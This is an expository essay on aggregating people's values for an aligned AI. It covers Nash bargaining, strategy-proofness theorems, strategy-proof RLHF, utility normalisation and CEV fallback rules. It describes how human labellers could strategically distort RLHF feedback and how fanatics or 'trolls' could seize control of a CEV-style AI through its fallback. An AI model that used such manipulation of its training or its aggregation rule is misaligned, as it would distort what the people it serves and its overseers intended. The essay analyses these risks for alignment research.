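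With several goods, people can also misstate which goods they prefer, and no declaration is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, let two people declare any concave utility functions, which are those that show no liking for risk. One possible equilibrium is the division a market would produce if both started with equal incomes and traded according to their true preferences. Dworkin's clamshell auction gives a similar result. Kıbrıs extended the finding to larger groups and to public goods, provided that everyone would rather have some of every good than go without any one of them.

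These results suggest that a contest in exaggeration does limited damage, at least when people are dividing ordinary goods. But the people in these models lie about their values without changing them. If Ann and Ben had to change their values to get the same effect, they might end up with shares that suited their old values instead of their new ones.

### Making every compromise unacceptable

Lotteries guarantee Ann a fraction of the best eligible agreement, but this protection has a gap because an agreement is eligible only if Ben prefers it to the fallback. Stuart_Armstrong (2013) used this gap in a LessWrong post, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*. In the post, the fallback comes from outside the bargain and does not depend on anyone's preferences. A liar who knows everyone else's preferences can still get any single outcome that beats the fallback for both sides by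 claiming that he prefers no deal to every other outcome.

Suppose Ann and Ben own a wood together and have three plans for it. If they cannot agree, a court will sell the wood to a stranger, an outcome both rate at zero.

| Plan | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell all the trees | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Fell half | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Fell none | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The Nash rule chooses to fell half. Suppose Ben comes to see felling any of these trees as a desecration, far worse than losing the wood, and rates both of the first two plans at −30. Felling none is then the only plan that both prefer to the sale. Allowing lotteries between plans doesn't bring back the compromise, because at −30 even a small chance of felling lowers the product. Ben gets the plan he always liked best, worth 10 by his original values instead of 7. His weight, the fallback and his utility of zero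 from it are all unchanged.

Armstrong describes this as about as bad as exploitation can get, but it has limits. The liar has to know what others want, and if both sides lie, they usually end up with the fallback. He leaves open how much damage small lies would do, and whether lying is still worthwhile for someone who does not know the other side's preferences. A parent who instils a conviction years before the bargain would have only a rough idea of what everyone else will want, and so risks overshooting. If Ann's parents have meanwhile taught her that leaving good timber to rot is a sin, the court sells the wood.

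### Why a rule that compromises leaves some gain

So far Ben has sometimes lied and sometimes changed. For the purpose of judging a rule, these turn out to be the same thing. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a better outcome, judged by their true values, by reporting different ones. In symbols, for every value profile u, every person i and every possible v,

uᵢ(F(u)) ≥ uᵢ(F(v, u₋ᵢ)).

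The gain from adopting values v is the right-hand side minus the left, so the inequality holds exactly when that gain is zero or less. The rule receives v whether someone adopts those values or falsely reports them, so it picks the same outcome in both cases. A rule is therefore strategy-proof exactly when nobody can gain by adopting different values. If the outcome is a lottery, uᵢ stands for expected utility.

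The proof assumes that people could come to hold any values they could report. In practice, most people cannot change their values at will, so a rule that fails the test may create little temptation to do so, but a rule that passes is safe however easily people's values change.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of a menu to show what the test requires. Ben's menu is all the outcomes he could bring about through the values he presents, with everyone else's values held fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when everybody always gets their favourite item from their own menu. In the case of the wood, Ben's menu includes felling none, because he can get that outcome by rejecting every other plan. The Nash rule gives him the compromise instead, so he gains the difference between the two by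 changing the values he presents.

In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about rules that choose among at least three options, may use lotteries, and take people's rankings as input. It assumes that people might hold any ranking without ties. If such a rule is strategy-proof and never gives any chance to an option if there is another that everyone prefers, it must be a random dictatorship. Under a random dictatorship, each person has a fixed chance of being drawn, and whoever is drawn gets their favourite option.

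The Nash rule uses more than rankings, so Gibbard's theorem does not quite cover it. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that the same conclusion holds when a rule also uses how strongly people prefer one option to another. Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, explains that when people may be indifferent between options, Hylland's theorem leaves only weak random dictatorships, which do not specify what happens if the person drawn has several favourites. One natural solution is to draw a second person to choose among those favourites, then a third if necessary. Brandl proves that no solution can meet a stricter standard of efficiency and still be strategy-proof, even in a much weaker sense.

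An equal-weight Nash bargain is efficient, uses lotteries and is not a random dictatorship. Hylland's theorem therefore implies that, if people's values can be anything at all, there is at least one value profile in which someone gains by adopting different values. The same is true of any other fixed weights, unless one person has all the weight.

A random dictatorship does bring it to zero, but can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. In the wood example, Ann and Ben would each have an even chance of getting their way. Ann's expected utility would be 5.5 and Ben's 6.5, whereas felling half would give each of them 7. A plan that is nobody's favourite has no chance of being chosen, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite. A random dictatorship may therefore be more useful as a fallback than as the final decision.

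The theorems do not apply when people's values are known to be limited in certain ways. If Ann and Ben are dividing a good and each cares only about getting more of it, the AI can always split it equally, and changing their attitudes to risk won't affect the result. With only two options, a majority vote is strategy-proof. Neither exception helps much with a dispute over factory farming, where many policies are possible and people hold almost every view of them.

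### Agreeing on the rule before anyone has values

A veil also changes when people agree to the rule. Economists who have studied the effects of this timing distinguish two constraints. A participation constraint requires that each person expect to do at least as well under the rule as by staying out. An incentive constraint requires that each person do at least as well by presenting their true values as by presenting false ones.

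Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 how much satisfying both reduces the gains from trade. If the seller and buyer in the earlier sealed-bid example could always trade when the buyer valued the good more, their combined expected gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. If each already knows their own valuation and can walk away, no set of rules can achieve more than 9/64, or about 0.141, without a subsidy. The sealed bids produced this same gain when neither side was tough.

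Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the whole 1/6 is attainable if both sides commit themselves before learning their valuations. Their scheme pays each person the benefit that others can expect from that person's reported valuation, and the other side funds the payment. Some people will regret joining once they learn their valuation, but nobody knows when they sign whether they will be one of them, so the participation constraint only has to hold on average.

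The incentive constraint remains even when people sign early, because they still have to report their valuations and the scheme relies on the payments to make honesty worthwhile. Similarly, a veil can secure agreement from people who would object if they knew what they were going to value, but those values still affect what they get.

The payments would also be difficult to reproduce. They need a currency that is worth the same to everybody at the margin, and a prior over values to calculate what others can expect. Even then, reporting one's values honestly is the best strategy only on average, for someone who does not know what the others want. Linking many decisions together can partly replace money, but few people would be willing to think of their convictions as tradable at a fixed rate.

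### Strategy-proof learning from human feedback

Researchers have recently begun to study the same trade-off in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes these people as becoming strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their choices.

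*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how someone could exploit this. In one example, two labellers each care about a different feature. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first labeller's feature and none of the second's. A method that adds up their utilities chooses A, with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller acts as though she dislikes the second feature as much as she likes her own, her reports cancel out the other labeller's preference and the method chooses B. Her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

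In the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But preventing such manipulation can also make results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategy-proof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with a hundred labellers. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies an earlier theorem by Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. If the rule is strategy-proof, either one fixed labeller decides everything or the outcome always comes from the same pair of options, and both can be terrible for everyone else.

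They then propose a method that does much better if the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others, which is a strong assumption. The method estimates how much each labeller values each feature, then takes the median for each feature. A labeller whose value for a feature is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also looks for behaviour that would do well even under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

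Some incentive to misreport remains, but its upper limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The result also approaches the best possible average as the number of labellers grows, if the comparisons per labeller grow fast enough. This does not contradict Hylland, even though a median is a kind of compromise, because the method assumes that people's preferences are a simple sum over separate features. Ben's objection to felling any trees would be hard to express in that form.

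Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that preferences add up over features, but they study how to combine preferences once the AI has learned them. They show that a random dictatorship is strategy-proof with any weights, as long as the designer fixes the weights before people report their preferences, even if participants do not know their own weights. This seems to be the published result closest to setting weights behind a veil. The AI does not need to choose a dictator at random, because a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery would, or come as close as the designer likes.

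Under the other strategy-proof rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, people vote separately on each question the AI faces. Each vote records which answer a person prefers, but not how strongly. This stops people from gaining by caring more, but it also stops a minority from conceding questions it cares little about in return for winning the one it cares about most. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss, compared with a random dictatorship, has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. One such group is the minority that strongly opposes animal cruelty, which CEV's negotiation was supposed to protect.

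Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their rules on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, with 2,387 people in the last dataset. An equal-weight random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible total utility, because few disputes set an intense minority against an indifferent majority. When choices were close to deterministic, it also spread utility more evenly than the alternatives. These results are encouraging, but they measure the loss from strategy-proofness among people who had no reason to cultivate intense preferences, since no earlier rule had rewarded them for doing so.

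Ordinary RLHF resembles these rules. If people answer comparisons without error, pooling their answers is equivalent to holding a separate vote on each question, which is strategy-proof. Each person's weight is the share of the answers they supply, so whoever recruits the labellers sets the weights. In practice, people answer somewhat inconsistently when they care little. Those with stronger preferences answer more consistently and therefore have slightly more influence on the result.

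Some people did worse under the random dictatorship, and under ordinary RLHF, than if the model had answered at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also consider a rule that maximises total utility while keeping everyone above a minimum. In the data on language models, it prevented the worst harms but reduced average utility, and the reduction grew as the minimum rose. Mathematically, the rule gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, and the amount depends on that person's preferences. If a designer starts with equal weights and then guarantees everyone a minimum, the weights depend on people's values again, and Ben can gain weight by coming to find other people's choices harder to bear.

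## Putting different people's values on one scale

Many proposals for value aggregation add up people's utilities instead of multiplying their gains. A sum needs no fallback, so Ben would gain nothing by coming to resent having no deal, unless having no deal is itself one of the options. Harsanyi's theorem also supports a sum. But a sum needs a scale factor for each person, and a chooser who knows nobody's values cannot supply one.

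### Why a weight in a sum depends on values

Suppose the AI picks the option x that maximises

a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

and a chooser behind a thick veil has written down 1 for every scale factor. The AI then reads Ben's values. Because utility has no natural unit, it could just as well record them with numbers ten times larger, and Ben would then count ten times as much. If the result is to depend on what Ben wants and not on how the AI happened to record it, his scale factor has to shrink as the numbers grow:

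aᵢ(k × uᵢ) = aᵢ(uᵢ)/k, for every positive number k.

No constant except zero satisfies this equation, so the AI has to calculate the scale factor from the utility function, using a formula called a normalisation rule. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* therefore calls "maximize total utility" a type error if taken literally. A chooser behind the veil can select the rule and add constant weights, for example so that Ann's normalised utility counts twice as much as Ben's. But Ben's scale factor will still change when his values change.

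The Nash bargain also has scale factors, but nobody has to supply them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that any outcome nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, so one can calculate the weights in that sum, which are the scale factors, from the outcome. For the Nash bargain, person i's scale factor is wᵢ/gᵢ*, their bargaining weight divided by their gain under the agreement. These factors depend on people's values, but the bargain itself determines them, so only w has to be fixed behind the veil.

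### Range normalisation

The simplest normalisation rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1. In symbols,

aᵢ = 1/(max uᵢ − min uᵢ).

Economists call adding up utilities on this scale "relative utilitarianism." *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) relates it to range voting, in which each voter gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and the candidate with the highest total wins.

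Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave relative utilitarianism its best-known justification in 1999. Harsanyi's theorem deals with one value profile at a time, so it doesn't determine how the weights would change if Ben's values changed. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) classes Dhillon and Mertens's theorem as "multi-profile", meaning that its axioms also connect the choices a rule makes for different value profiles, a connection that anyone studying incentives needs.

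One axiom requires that adding or removing a redundant option leave the ranking of the other options unchanged. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. A person's scale factor therefore cannot depend on how many options they find mediocre, which is roughly why only the best and worst options can set the scale.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that range normalisation prevents anyone from overshadowing other people by reporting enormous utilities, because it scales them back down. But the shape of Ben's utility function still affects the outcome, as it does under the Nash rule.

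Suppose Ben and Ann are dividing 100 units and both have linear utility. Every division gives the same total utility, so assume the AI breaks the tie by splitting the units equally. Then suppose Ben stops wanting more than 90 units. His utility now rises from 0 to 1 over 90 units, while Ann's still takes 100, so each of those 90 units adds more to the total if it goes to Ben. He gets 90 and Ann gets 10. Becoming slightly easier to satisfy has gained him 40 units by his original values. Ann could respond by becoming content with 80, which would give her 80 and Ben 20. They would stop only when both were content with about 50.

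The result also depends on which options the AI uses to set the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or deleting a dominated option, one that everybody likes less than some other option, can change what relative utilitarianism recommends. The wood that Ann and Ben own shows how this affects incentives. With the same utilities as before, including 0 for the forced sale and −30 for any felling once Ben comes to oppose it, range normalisation gives these results:

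| Options that set the scale | Ben's values unchanged | Ben opposed to any felling |
|---|---|---|
| The three plans | Fell half | Tie between felling all and felling none |
| The three plans and the sale | Fell half | Fell none |

Everybody prefers felling none to the sale, so there is no reason to choose the sale. But including it as an option means Ben gets his favourite plan. With only the three plans, felling none is Ann's worst option, so its utility for her is 0. Adding the sale raises that utility to 0.22, which breaks the tie in Ben's favour.

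Dhillon and Mertens avoided this problem by assuming a set of options wide enough to contain everyone's best and worst possible outcomes. For a powerful AI, that set would include the best and worst things it could do to Ann, most of which have nothing to do with trees. Her preferences about the wood would then take up only a tiny part of her scale.

### Variance normalisation

Partly because of this weakness, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prefer a different rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about uncertainty between moral theories but think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible world contains ten billion happy lives and the worst contains ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in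 an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying.

Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad according to the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is according to the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts nearly every option into one of two categories, so almost any disagreement spans its whole range.

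Variance normalisation instead considers how a person rates all the options. If there are m options and ūᵢ is person i's average utility across them, then

σᵢ² = (1/m) × the sum over all options of (uᵢ(x) − ūᵢ)², and aᵢ = 1/σᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the person's utilities are. Everyone's utilities have the same spread after normalisation.

The case for this rule rests on what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the principle of equal say. One of their two ways of making it precise treats a person's m utilities as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has the same number for every coordinate, and so doesn't affect which option has the highest sum. A person's say is then the distance from their point to the nearest point of complete indifference. The straight-line distance is proportional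 to σᵢ. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. For example, using the largest difference on any single coordinate leads back to range normalisation.

The other argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose one person gets a tiny amount of extra weight, and nothing is known about what anybody else wants. That person can expect the decision to improve by some amount, judged by their own values. Variance normalisation is the only rule that makes this expected improvement equal for everyone, measured on the rule's own scale. Someone behind a thick veil could accept this as a reason for choosing the rule, since the argument makes no assumption about which values people will have.

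A narrow method of normalisation rescales everyone's utilities separately for each decision. When there are only two options, this gives each person the same difference in utility between them, however much they care, which amounts to a majority vote. Majority votes can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a broad method, which uses one scale for all the decisions that might arise and therefore needs a probability for each set of options. They propose using the decision-maker's prior, so that the scale doesn't change with experience. A chooser behind the veil could also specify these probabilities, but the AI would still have to read Ben's values to find his σ.

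### A person who likes exactly one option

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) gives a counterexample in which variance normalisation gives one person, Bob, control of an AI. Bob assigns the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to all others. Everyone else has ordinary values, under which many options are close to the best and many are close to the worst.

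Give Bob's one good option a utility of 1 and the remaining m − 1 options a utility of 0. His average utility is 1/m and his variance is (1/m)(1 − 1/m), so his standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. After normalisation, the gap between his good option and any other is

m/√(m − 1), which is about √m when m is large.

Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2 and a gap of 2. If m is 10²⁰, Bob's gap is about 10¹⁰, so he can outvote about 5 billion such people, even if they all dislike his option and agree on another that they like.

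An AI could easily have more than 10²⁰ options. Cederborg considers successors it might build that give each person a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. The votes of just two people's delegates could then be set in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, which would raise Bob's gap to about 10²⁰. Cederborg notes that Bob would also win under two other rules that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered, which equalise the mean absolute deviation from the median or the mean absolute difference between options. Under those rules, Bob's gap grows in proportion to m instead of its square root, so he gets even more power.

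The arguments for equal say average over many possible decisions, so they do not prevent this. If the options are a short list drawn at random, Bob's favourite is almost never on it, and his enormous scale factor makes no difference. But an AI that can consider every possible future will always find Bob's favourite.

Few people are born with values like Bob's, but people would have a very strong incentive to acquire them. A movement could win by teaching just one member to regard one exact future as the only acceptable one. If a rival movement did the same with a different future, the two extremists' influence would roughly cancel out, and everyone else would decide between their two plans.

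One possible repair is for the chooser behind the veil to group possible futures into, say, 100 broad classes, treat each class as equally likely and ignore differences within a class. Bob's gap would then be about 10, and he could outvote only five of the people who like half the options. But someone would have to decide which differences between futures are too small to matter, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering what people value.

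Range normalisation stops Bob. His gap is 1, and anyone who thinks his option is among the worst possible has a gap of nearly 1 between it and a good alternative, so a few of them can outvote him. But it also gives absolutists the kind of influence that Sophie's absolutist theory had. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four covers 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian scale. One sincere absolutist could therefore outvote nearly 5 billion of these utilitarians on whether to lie to the murderer.

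Armstrong looked for a satisfactory weighting and reported in *Gains from trade* that every candidate had problems. Range normalisation had the most good properties, but he called it "a very silly one".

### Fixing a ratio in advance

There is nevertheless a strong argument for agreeing on a ratio between Ann's utility and Ben's before they know which decisions they will face. Suppose an AI will make one of two decisions for them, with equal probability. The table gives Ann's utility and then Ben's:

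| Decision | Unequal option | Equal option | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 10 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the AI strikes a separate Nash bargain in each decision and can use lotteries, it chooses the unequal option with probability 1/6. Ann's expected utility is then 5 and Ben's is 3.33 in the first decision, and the reverse in the second, so each averages 4.17. If the AI instead maximises the equally weighted sum of their utilities, it always chooses the unequal option, because that option's total utility is 10 and the other's is 8. Each then averages 5. As long as neither knows which decision is coming, both should prefer that the AI maximise the sum.

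Suppose the AI always maximises u₁ + μu₂, where μ is a fixed ratio. No other plan could give both people a higher expected utility, because it would then have a higher expected value of u₁ + μu₂, which the AI already maximises in every decision. Conversely, if lotteries are available, any plan that cannot be improved for both people maximises a sum of this kind in every decision, with the same μ throughout (or counts only one of them). Renegotiating μ for each decision therefore gives both people less expected utility than they could have had.

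The ratio need not be exact, since any μ between 2/3 and 3/2 gives Ann and Ben 5 each. But the argument for a fixed ratio doesn't determine μ. If the AI recorded Ann's values with numbers ten times larger and still used equal weights, it would choose her favourite in the first decision and the equal option in the second. On the original scale, Ann could then expect 7 and Ben 2. No other plan would be better for both of them, so the argument doesn't rule out this result.

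The AI could tie the ratio to something everyone values, such as money, by counting a dollar as worth the same to each person. If Ben then came to care half as much about money, everything else he wanted would count double. This is less of a problem if people have to pay for what they get. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows that when both parties have enough of a shared resource to pay for any change to the agreement, the Nash bargain maximises the total surplus and splits it equally. Ben would have to compensate Ann for what he took, though this works only if Ann accepts payment for the things she cares about.

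For someone who wants value-free weights, a better way to get the 5 apiece is to keep the Nash bargain but make it once, over a plan that covers both decisions. The plan that always chooses the unequal option has a product of 5 × 5 = 25, higher than any other plan's, and it still has the highest product if Ann's utilities are rescaled. The bargain then sets the ratio between Ann and Ben, so nobody has to choose it in advance. The benefit in the example comes from agreeing early, and adding utilities is only one way to get it.

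Even if the parties agree on weights early, the ratio between those weights may not stay constant. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a constant ratio is efficient if the parties have the same beliefs. If they disagree about what will happen, they do better to let the weights shift over time towards whoever predicted events more accurately. They would accept this at the start because each expects to be right.

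### Rationing strong claims

Another way to put people on one scale is to limit how often they can claim to care a great deal. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, illustrate this with two people choosing between options a and b. Each person's utility for b, minus their utility for a, is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. When the two disagree, total utility is highest if the one who cares more gets their way. But with only one decision, both would claim a difference of size 2, so the best available rule is a vote with a coin toss to settle ties. Compared with tossing a coin every time, the vote gains each person 0.375 on average, and a rule based on how much they really cared would gain them 0.4375.

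When there are many such decisions, the rule requires each person to announce −2 on a quarter of them, −1 on another quarter, and so on, matching the frequencies that the prior predicts. It then treats the announcements as true. A person who makes a strong claim about a minor matter has one fewer strong claim to make about something important, so they can't exaggerate on every decision.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any target rule that is efficient in expectation. As the number of decisions K grows, the benefit of lying disappears, even for people who coordinate their lies. Anyone who is as truthful as the ration allows can expect close to what the target rule would give them, whatever the others do. The ration forces people to misstate some preferences, because their real ones never exactly match the predicted frequencies. The misstated share is on the order of 1/√K,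 or roughly 10% for a hundred decisions and 1% for ten thousand.

This comes closer than either normalisation rule to a value-free scale. If everyone gets the same ration of strong claims, based on the same prior over values, Ben gets no more of them by coming to care more about everything. He could still gain by caring more about decisions where he is likely to face opposition and less about the rest, though he would then lose some of the rest, which would be a loss by his original values.

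The ration also disadvantages people who sincerely care about more decisions than the prior predicts. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller who places a high value on all 500 of the goods she owns. The ration would make her sell some of them at a loss, so they add a right to withdraw from the whole scheme. Such a seller is rare in their model because her valuations are independent of one another, but people's convictions are often related across decisions. Someone who cares deeply about animals will care about every decision on farming, and adding more decisions of that kind will not make her fit the ration any better.

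Other results limit what linking can achieve with fewer decisions or less information. *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* (Hortala-Vallve, 2007) shows that in a voting setting, no finite number of linked decisions achieves full efficiency. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies someone who delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent. If the delegator has no idea how the decisions' circumstances are jointly distributed, linking the decisions gains them nothing. A veil thick enough to exclude a prior over values might therefore also remove the benefit of rationing. The same paper reports Ball and Kattwinkel's finding that slightly wrong quotas cause only bounded errors, so a rough prior may still be useful.

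### The choice of a successor

Cederborg argues that a powerful AI presents Bob with only one decision that matters, which is what successor it should create. If that is right, people have no other important decision to save their strong claims for. Adding a thousand routine decisions would not help, because the scheme depends on the decisions having similar stakes. Everyone would use their strong claims on the choice of successor and make weak claims about the rest.

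The AI could instead divide the choice of successor into many separate questions, such as how the new system should treat animals or who may switch it off. It would then ration everyone's strong claims across those questions, and Bob would have the same ration as anybody else. He could push for each feature of his preferred design, but he could not express his view that the design is worthless unless every feature is right.

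That would probably stop him from taking over, but it would also prevent other people from expressing reasonable preferences about combinations. For example, someone might accept a system that nobody can switch off only if it has very little power. The division would also have to be permanent. If people could later vote on whether to replace the whole system at once, that vote would give Bob back the single decision that the division had split up.

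## Choosing the fallback without looking at anyone's values

The Nash bargain doesn't need a scale, but it does need a fallback, and Ben's first gain of 20 units came entirely from a change in how he felt about his fallback. The parliamentary version of CEV has a fallback that looks ideal for a chooser behind a thick veil. Each person's delegate must negotiate as though the AI will settle the final vote by drawing one ballot at random, although it won't. A delegate who refuses every deal therefore expects a 1/n chance of getting their person's favourite outcome. This fallback is a random dictatorship, which treats everyone alike and which a designer can set up without looking at anyone's values.

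### How a random dictator rewards malice

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg showed that this fallback can give control to a tiny group of fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic and sincerely want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly and that the delegates vote only once, on which successor the AI should build.

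Without an agreement, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, and every delegate must act as if there is a small chance it will happen. The heretics' delegates would rather accept a lesser punishment than run that risk. The fanatics would also prefer a likely lesser punishment to an unlikely maximum one, so both sides vote for the lesser punishment. It can still be terrible, as long as the AI can devise something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each mind for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

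A person's power under this arrangement grows with the harm they want to do. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that someone who wants to inflict a minor harm can extract only a minor concession, while whoever wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible gains the largest advantage.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in his 2023 note on Arbital. In his example, 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves if they could, and, compared with nothing, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. These people, whom he calls trolls, could "steal the entire future". He agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the fallback. He also said that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

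A simple model, not in Yudkowsky's note, shows how much the trolls would get from a Nash bargain. Two blocs share one unit of resources. The trolls have a 1% chance of being the dictator and a weight of 0.01, and the rest have a 99% chance and a weight of 0.99. Each bloc's utility equals its share of the resources, with one exception. The trolls slightly prefer to harm the rest, so the rest would have a utility of −h if the trolls were dictators. This preference is too small to affect the trolls' own utility figures.

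The fallback is then worth 0.01 to the trolls and 0.99 − 0.01h to the rest. An agreement under which nobody harms anyone gives the two blocs a combined utility of 1, which is 0.01h more than the fallback does. The Nash rule gives each bloc its fallback plus a part of this surplus in proportion to its weight, so the trolls get

0.01 + 0.01 × 0.01h = 0.01 + 0.0001h.

| Harm (h) | Value of the fallback to the rest | Most the trolls could demand | Trolls' share under the Nash rule |
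|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 100% | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 100% | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's figures correspond to the row for h = 100. The fallback is then slightly worse for the rest than having nothing and being left alone, so they would give the trolls the entire future to avoid it. The trolls would get that much if they could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The Nash rule gives the trolls only 2%, which is still twice what they would get if they had no wish to harm anyone.

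The trolls get everything once h reaches 9,900. Someone with an h that high would give up everything the AI could offer rather than face a 1 in 9,901 chance of hell. Many people might well feel that way about the worst a superintelligence could do to them.

If trolls make up a share p of the population, the formula becomes p + p²h. A review published with Cederborg's 2023 post gives a smaller example, with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. If the other four bargain as a bloc, and a spanking is five times as bad for them as having all the cake is good, the sadist's share of the cake doubles from 20% to 40%. A single troll among eight billion people would need an h of about 6 × 10¹⁹ to take everything. It is unclear whether anyone could fear hell that much, but the AI's ability to devise new torments sets no obvious limit on that fear.

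Cederborg's fanatics are more dangerous than these trolls because they want the punishment itself. Suppose they make up 1% of the population and care about nothing else, and that their gain and the heretics' loss are both proportional to the severity of the punishment. Under the fallback, the average punishment is 1% of the maximum. Any agreement with a lower average would be worse for the fanatics, so everyone else suffers, on average, 1% of the worst that the AI could do to them.

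This fallback gives both sides an incentive to change their values. A movement that originally wanted only resources would gain 0.0001h by acquiring a slight taste for cruelty, without ever having to act on it. The rest would gain by learning to fear hell less, since lowering h from 1,000 to 100 would cut their loss to the trolls from 11% of the resources to 2%. A random dictatorship is strategy-proof when it makes the final decision, but not when it is the fallback, because what people would do as dictator then affects what others will concede to them.

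Removing the element of chance is not a good fix either. Delegates who expected the AI to simply count votes would have no reason to make concessions to a minority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives the example of a 51% majority who agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The majority would get its way, however strongly the 49% objected.

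### Fixing the outcome as well as the procedure

The random dictatorship fails because it fixes only a procedure. Everyone has the same chance of winning the draw, but the outcome depends on what the winner wants, so the trolls' values determine how bad the fallback is for everyone else. To prevent this, the chooser behind the veil has to name a specific outcome as the fallback.

Suppose the chooser decides that nobody gets any resources if talks fail. Both blocs then have a fallback of 0, the surplus is 1, and the trolls get 0.01. Suppose instead that each bloc gets resources in proportion to its numbers, with no way to harm the other. The fallbacks are then 0.01 and 0.99, there is no surplus to divide, and the trolls again get 0.01. Neither calculation contains h, so the trolls can't increase their share by being crueler, nor the rest by becoming less afraid.

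Fixing the fallback outcome does not prevent Ben's original gain of 20 units, because the fallback was already fixed in that case and only his feeling about it changed. The chooser also cannot prevent the gain by writing down a number for Ben's utility, because utility has no natural zero.

The chooser could, however, name an agreement to stand in for the fallback. For example, the AI could measure everyone's gains from an agreement under which nobody gets any units, and ignore how people feel about having no agreement. Ben's new pride would then make no difference, and he would get 50 units. But the AI might impose an agreement that Ben sincerely considers worse than no deal. If he valued having no deal as much as 60 units, he would still get 50.

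### No AI, the status quo or equal shares

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. Any fallback the chooser picks will therefore favour the people who would be happiest with it.

One candidate is whatever would happen if nobody built the AI. This fallback still depends on people's values, because the AI would have to predict how they would behave in that world. A movement that would start a war in a world without the AI could demand concessions for the same reason as the trolls, although it could probably do less damage than a superintelligence. The AI might also predict that somebody else would soon build a worse AI and kill everyone. Most people would then accept almost any agreement, and those who did not mind extinction would have the most bargaining power.

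The status quo on some past date is easier to determine, and nobody can alter it by changing their values later. But it preserves whatever advantages people had on that date. If Ben owned 40 units and Ann owned none, he would get 70 of the 100. A chooser who doesn't know whether they will be Ann or Ben has no obvious reason to want this.

An equal division of resources avoids this objection. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose something similar for a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right. The donor divides the money among the theories in proportion to their probability and spends each share as that theory recommends, unless bargaining under the Nash rule yields a plan that is better by every theory's standards. If one theory favours deworming pills for distant children and the other favours local soup kitchens, there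 is no such plan, and the donor splits the money between the two causes.

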